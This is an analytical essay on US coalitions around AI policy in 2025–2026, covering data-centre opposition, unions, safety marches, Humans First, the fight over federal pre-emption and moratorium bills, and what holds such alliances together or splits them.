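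Companies were also releasing stronger models, announcing lay-offs that they blamed on AI, and proposing data centres in more towns, while news organisations covered all of it. Public First's slides, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), describe the hostility as "uniquely American" at the moment, which helps narrow down the causes. New models reach Britain and Germany too, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. That leaves causes that were stronger in the United States, such as its building boom, electricity prices and campaigns, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

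Public opinion can also influence the campaigns. Humans First, for example, took up data centres only after conservatives had begun to get angry about them. Sanders had an audience for a moratorium partly because residents were already fighting for local moratoriums. If campaigners choose a cause that is already popular, the dates alone will make it seem that they made it popular.

The national protest in July probably involved a few thousand people, while a rise of 33 points among registered voters represents more than 50 million people, almost none of whom can have met a protester. The coalition could have reached them through the news or through politicians. To find out whether it did, pollsters would have to question the same people repeatedly and record what they had seen. Researchers could also compare towns that had a protest with similar towns where organisers had planned one but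 called it off, as Bahar and Wright did with data centres.

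## What held the coalitions together and what split them

In three of the seven cases, people with a local or economic grievance mostly organised without the safety movement. In the other four, someone tried to unite the causes.

| Case | Shared demand | Main members | Place of extinction risk | What they won | What divided them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local opposition | Cancel a data centre or ban new ones | Residents, environmental groups | Rarely mentioned | Cancelled projects, local bans, New York's order | Construction jobs, party loyalty |
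| Unions | Limits on AI at work | AFL-CIO unions | Mostly absent | Hollywood contracts | Construction work against office and care work |
| San Francisco tenants | None shared with safety groups | Tenant groups | Absent | Some protection from eviction | Remedies that do not overlap |
| Safety marches | A conditional pause, later a treaty | Safety groups, Pull the Plug, later an environmental speaker | Central | Sympathetic remarks by company heads | How much time to give other causes |
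| Declaration and joint letters | A superintelligence ban in one text, no federal pre-emption in others | Safety groups, unions, churches, figures from left and right | A ban in the declaration, no mention in the letters | Pre-emption kept out of law | Whether to trade state laws for federal safety rules |
| Humans First | First a refusal of "Big AI" money, later a local say over data centres | Trump supporters and, briefly, progressives | Prominent at the launch, later last on a list | 142 protests, publicity | Party loyalty, trust |
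| Federal moratorium bill | No new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards | Left-wing Democrats, the nurses' union | In the Senate findings, weaker in the House version | No law, but similar demands in state campaigns | Construction jobs, doubts on the left |

### Blocking a law and writing one

The clearest wins in the table came from campaigns to block something. Residents stopped particular data centres, and an alliance that ranged from unions to Trump supporters kept Congress from overriding state AI laws. Such campaigns are easy to join because partners need not agree on what should happen instead. Partners proposing a new law have to settle whom it covers, what it requires and who checks compliance, and disagreement over any of these can drive a partner away.

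American institutions probably make the pattern look stronger than it is. Most bills in Congress fail regardless of who opposes them, so an alliance that wants to block one starts with an advantage. It can still lose, as environmental groups did over the permitting bill in November 2026, when some of their usual allies wanted the power lines and the construction work. Coalitions have also written rules, but the most successful of these rules, such as the Ohio towns' bans, were close to outright refusals.

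Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the alliance against pre-emption has made it harder to pass a safety law. In *The Flood*, written in the summer of 2026, he calls the alliance "almost impossibly broad", which makes it good at mobilising against the Trump administration's early hands-off approach but hard to redirect. He gives the example of the draft Great American AI Act. He thinks child-safety groups and unions would never give up state laws in exchange for federal rules on the most powerful models. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors. Leicht says the advertisements left out the draft's safety measures and linked pre-emption to murders and school shootings. He worries that politicians who care about safety and are willing to compromise will conclude that it isn't worth trying.

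Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. The groups that rejected it were betting that growing public concern would bring a better offer. The bill was revised in July, and Americans for Responsible Innovation called the new version an improvement. This supports the groups' judgment, though the sponsors may have had other reasons to revise the bill.

### Whether a broad agenda pushes out extinction

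In September 2025, Leicht had argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* against building a popular movement at all, predicting that neighbouring causes would capture it. Complicated arguments about losing control of AI would attract few people, so organisers would have to recruit those who worried about jobs or the environment, or who disliked technology companies. Those causes have simpler demands and more visible results. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, which lets them move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits without seeming to change the subject. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so an AI safety movement's leaders would find it hard to justify a change of plan, and their supporters would drift towards causes with visible results.

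Demands would also go out of date. Leicht's examples include a limit on training at 10^25 computing operations, like the one PauseAI proposed in 2024. Experts can drop an obsolete proposal quickly, but a mass movement that has marched for it may see the change as a betrayal. He compares this to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different reasons behind one policy and then could not move them to another.

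Alex McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First, and John Sherman, who now runs a group called the AI Risk Network, think safety advocates have little to lose. Transformer points out that extinction already came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic. McCoy expects Congress to legislate on AI and thinks the organised groups that turn up will decide what the law contains. Sherman imagines a family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. An organiser could start with any of these worries, which Sherman calls "side roads", and work towards the larger worry about extinction.

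There is some evidence that anger about data centres has made people more receptive to extinction warnings. Fortune (2026) notes that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, there was "no meaningful public backlash to piggyback onto". By September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's warning of an AI apocalypse went viral, most Americans opposed having a data centre nearby. But AI models had also become far more capable by then, and the heads of AI companies were issuing their own warnings.

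In the four deliberate attempts to join causes, extinction risk stayed most prominent when people who already feared it wrote the text. The Future of Life Institute put a ban on superintelligence into the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which two national unions signed, and Sanders put Hinton's estimate into his bill. When others took over, the subject became less prominent. It fell to the bottom of Humans First's list under Amy Kremer, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's summary of the House bill used vaguer words. Four cases are few, but they suggest that safety groups should worry more about who drafts the text than about who joins them.

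McCoy's account of the problem shows how the subject can change from extinction to corporate power. He calls jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms", and says the disease is a group of unaccountable billionaires concentrating power in their companies. Many people can agree with that without fearing extinction.

Leicht would prefer narrow groups, each speaking for people it represents. He praises Encode, which combined its work as a youth organisation with legislation against sexual images of children. Workers and artists could have similar groups. Such a group is hard to capture because it never claimed to stand for everything, and its mistakes do less damage to other safety organisations. But an artists' group has no particular reason to bring up extinction, so someone else would still need to raise it.

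Leicht also feared that paid organising would discredit genuine public anger. He thinks 99 senators voted against pre-emption in 2025 because they believed the opposition came from ordinary people. Six months after his essay, critics accused Humans First of being the kind of front he had described. The accusation hurt the group, but it doesn't seem to have made politicians doubt that the wider anger was genuine. Voters later passed dozens of local measures against data centres.

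### Allies who make false claims

The disagreement is about whether to correct allies who spread false figures about data centres. Nobody involved openly defends lying, and Masley knows of no safety group that spreads such figures itself.

Masley's main reason for correcting them is credibility. Safety advocates ask the public to believe something extraordinary about the future, and people who see them bend the truth about something as easy to check as water will reasonably doubt the rest. He compares the advocates to someone in the 1930s who has worked out that nuclear weapons are possible. If that person wins support with tricks, rivals with other theories will use tricks too, and the public will split into hostile camps before the weapon exists.

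Masley also thinks the false claims make the real danger harder to see. He kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot because they thought it was terrible for the environment, so they had missed the easiest evidence that AI was improving quickly. People who see AI as a stupid waste of water will also find it hard to believe that it could become dangerously capable. And a movement that recruits with bad statistics will tend to attract people who don't check them.

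The post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, on a forum for effective altruists, argues that "well actually" replies about data centres do the safety movement more harm than good, because the people being corrected hear one more educated person calling the public stupid. It recommends that advocates, even if they still correct some errors, acknowledge what is right in the complaint, for example that companies follow few rules and care little about the towns where they build.

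A stronger case for tolerance is that speakers at a march don't vouch for everything the other speakers say. If a national safety charity publicly contradicts residents' claims about water, the developer can quote its statement at the next hearing, and the residents will remember that the charity seemed to take the developer's side. The charity also has limited time, and correcting its allies' figures may not be the best use of it.

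Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that if safety advocates allied with broader anti-AI groups, passionate people with "a really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding" would overwhelm the alliance. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, replied in the same article that technical and policy experts underestimate how well the public can understand complex subjects.

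The case for staying silent about a weak claim is reasonable on a shared stage but much weaker for a joint letter, where every signatory endorses the figures. Relying on a weak claim can also lose the coalition supporters. If a resident's only objection is water use, the coalition loses her support when she learns that the figure was wrong, or when the developer installs a closed cooling loop.

### Whether a moratorium replaces rules on models

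Masley fears that voters will settle for a ban on data centres, after which rules for AI models may look like an unnecessary second bill. Sanders tried to avoid this by making such rules a condition for ending his moratorium. New York has both a law on advanced models and a moratorium, but the law came first. The governors who won in November after promising moratoriums will be a better test if their legislatures send them bills about AI models.

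Moratoriums could also make a later pause harder to enforce. Companies train their most powerful models on a small number of enormous campuses, which give off so much heat that they are hard to hide. Masley thinks this is lucky, because anyone enforcing limits on training needs to know where it happens. If moratoriums pushed companies to build smaller, more scattered data centres, or to build abroad, inspection would be harder.

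### Whether the cause will become partisan

In *AI is on the march*, a report for Social Change Lab, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) found that AI campaigners were divided between those working on present harms and those who put extinction first. Rogers told Transformer that climate groups can use very different tactics, from street protests to shareholder campaigns, because they all want to slow and reverse global heating. Striking screenwriters, residents fighting a data centre and researchers who worry about superintelligence have no such common goal. She suggested that the groups meet regularly to look for one, though she wondered whether they could ever agree. The lab also wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that protests about AI remain "disparate and localized".

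The climate movement had a single goal but still became partisan in the United States. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from 2026, blames industries that stood to lose from climate policy, which spent decades presenting it as a left-wing hobby, and activists, who helped them by taking positions on many unrelated causes. Sceptical Republicans then concluded that the climate was one item in a package they disliked. The essay imagines an astronomer who announces that an asteroid may hit the Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform, so that people begin to wonder how worried she is. It therefore advises safety advocates to take the political positions their aim requires, such as regulating computing power, and to keep quiet about everything else.

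By that test, opposing federal pre-emption is defensible, but campaigning for rent control in San Francisco is not. Campaigns against data centres are harder to classify, because a national halt to construction would slow AI development, while a fight over building on one farm mostly would not.

One reader objected that keeping away from the left had hurt the safety movement, because people who might have learned from the left to distrust commercial motives instead joined AI companies and helped them race. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which is a poor basis for an alliance about its power, and named Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis as possible allies. This account of the left and of Republicans is too simple, because Sanders takes AI's power seriously and some Republicans support the AI industry.

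PauseAI US tries to build broad support without taking a political side. Felix De Simone, its organising director, who began his career in environmental policy, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions. He wanted bipartisan messages and said the group had to avoid the kind of polarisation seen over climate "at all costs". Humans First ended up with nearly the opposite rule. Its supporters could have different demands, but Kremer thought they needed leaders from their own side of politics.

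Adding other causes can also win support. In *Combining climate economic and social policy builds public support for climate action* (2020), Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes asked a representative sample of 2,476 Americans about packages that, like the Green New Deal, joined climate measures to social programmes. The packages were drawn from 40 policies. Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee made people more favourable to the climate measures, according to the abstract published by Auburn University. But the researchers warned that the strategy could put off centrists and conservatives. Average support can rise because one party becomes much keener while the other becomes slightly more hostile, and a bill that needs 60 Senate votes may then be no closer to passing.

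So far, Americans divide by party more over data centres than over AI itself. In a 2025 Pew poll reported by Transformer, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The partisan gap over data centres widened during 2026, so a safety group that campaigns mainly on data centres may come to be seen as partisan.

Money can make this worse. Political funds on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on Alex Bores's primary in New York, which he lost to Micah Lasher. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that $19 million was not enough to win Bores the race, and that such fights have encouraged congressional leaders to tell members to avoid the subject. He recommends having many separate safety organisations that can speak to different political camps, so that opponents have no single group to attack.

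### Alliances that depend on an unclear word

Some alliances hold together only because their members misunderstand one another. AI researcher Andrew Critch calls these conflationary alliances in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). He had asked about 30 people what they meant by "consciousness" and recalled 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake, and feeling pleasure and pain. Almost all of them thought consciousness was valuable, but more than 80% seemed surprised when he told them about the other answers.

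Critch argued that a conflationary alliance grows because its members confuse different meanings of the same word. If each meaning has its own supporters, a word with 17 meanings can unite all of them behind the claim that the thing matters. Defining the word would split the alliance, so members tend to resist a definition, sometimes deliberately and sometimes out of habit. His evidence was informal, since he took few notes and reported people's answers from memory, and some readers thought his method could not support his conclusions about consciousness. The idea of a conflationary alliance doesn't depend on those results, and Critch suggested that "safety" might be another word that holds one together.

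Campaigners already use "superintelligence" and "pause" in different senses, which could hide disagreements within a coalition. Two groups could support a ban on superintelligence for months before discovering that only one of them wants to stop the model a company has just announced. "Pause" can mean a treaty on AI training or a year without new data centres. If a company or a senator offered the weaker version, half the coalition might think the campaign had won.

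Members of the alliance against pre-emption know they have different reasons for opposing it, but they agree on what a vote against a bill means. A coalition's members can therefore differ widely without confusion, as long as they agree on exactly what they are asking for.

A critic told Joseph Miller that drastic policies need supporters who understand superintelligence, and agreement on a demand would not satisfy that critic. Voters can support a treaty without following every technical argument. The million people who rallied for a nuclear freeze in 1982 did not all understand missile guidance, but they knew what a nuclear weapon was. Supporters who think of superintelligence as a better chatbot may accept a law that requires testing models before release but does not restrict training. The objection therefore matters most once negotiations begin, when someone has to recognise a bad substitute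 for the original demand.

### When mixed alliances last

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of dozens of studies, suggests that groups that constantly meet and plan together need much more common ideology than loose alliances, which can manage with little. In the late nineteenth century, for example, American farmers, temperance campaigners and consumer groups all fought for pure food. The farmers blamed big business in the East, while the temperance campaigners thought impure food led to drinking, and these different explanations helped to broaden the movement. The joint letters on AI resemble this kind of loose alliance. Humans First asked Trump supporters and progressives to share an organisation, which required far more trust.

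Shared beliefs didn't always keep groups together either. PauseAI and Stop AI both fear that AI could cause human extinction, but they split over whether to break the law. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune in April 2026 that she "kicked them out," referring to Stop AI's founders.

A common threat is one of the strongest reasons for groups to co-operate, and an alliance can collapse when the threat fades. Van Dyke and Amos describe an American anti-war coalition that dissolved after Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leaders as the problem. The alliance against pre-emption could also dissolve if Congress or a new president abandoned the idea.

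Unions and environmentalists have worked together before and then split over energy projects. *Blue-Green Coalitions* (Gould, Lewis and Roberts, 2004) examines the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, which many people saw as the start of a lasting partnership. The two sides had hardly worked together beforehand. Union speakers talked mostly about wages and jobs, and environmental groups about logging and endangered species. Eighteen months later they were opponents, after Vice-President Dick Cheney asked union leaders to support oil drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge and the construction of thousands of power plants. They split again over the Keystone XL oil pipeline, when four unions sided with the fossil fuel industry, according to The Nation. The Daily Climate names the Laborers among the building-trades unions that wanted the jobs. Data centres have now divided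 construction unions from environmentalists in much the same way.

Gould and colleagues put much of the blame on environmentalists, who expected unions to support their causes but said little about factory closures or falling wages. They thought unions would find better partners in groups fighting pollution in poor neighbourhoods, whose members lived near the same plants, than in wilderness groups. Safety organisations have begun to support their allies in return by signing a letter about workers' rights, though supporting a strike would be a harder test.

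Unequal resources can also strain a coalition. Van Dyke and Amos describe how the Ogoni people of Nigeria played down their main aim, political autonomy, and stressed pollution to win help from international organisations. A rich partner can change a poorer one's message without intending to. It can also appear to control the alliance, as the Center for AI Safety appeared to with Humans First.

Alliances last longer when they include people both sides already trust, whom researchers call bridge builders. Van Dyke and Amos say their importance "cannot be overstated". In Wisconsin, regular contact between unions and environmental groups led each to take up issues it had ignored. Their network lasted ten years, then collapsed, partly because the unions could no longer provide staff and other support. The New Jersey Work Environment Council, founded in 1986, is one of the most durable alliances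 of this kind, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Unions and Environmentalists Can Work Together*.

The AI safety movement has made at least one small, local attempt to build a similar coalition. The founder of the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, whom *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* calls Max, was already an experienced organiser for other causes. The coalition's members include two unions with about 1,000 members each and an effective altruism group at Carnegie Mellon University. They are working towards a treaty between the United States and China, so extinction risk is still on the agenda. The University of Pittsburgh's Democrats have also joined, and the post mentions no Republican counterpart.
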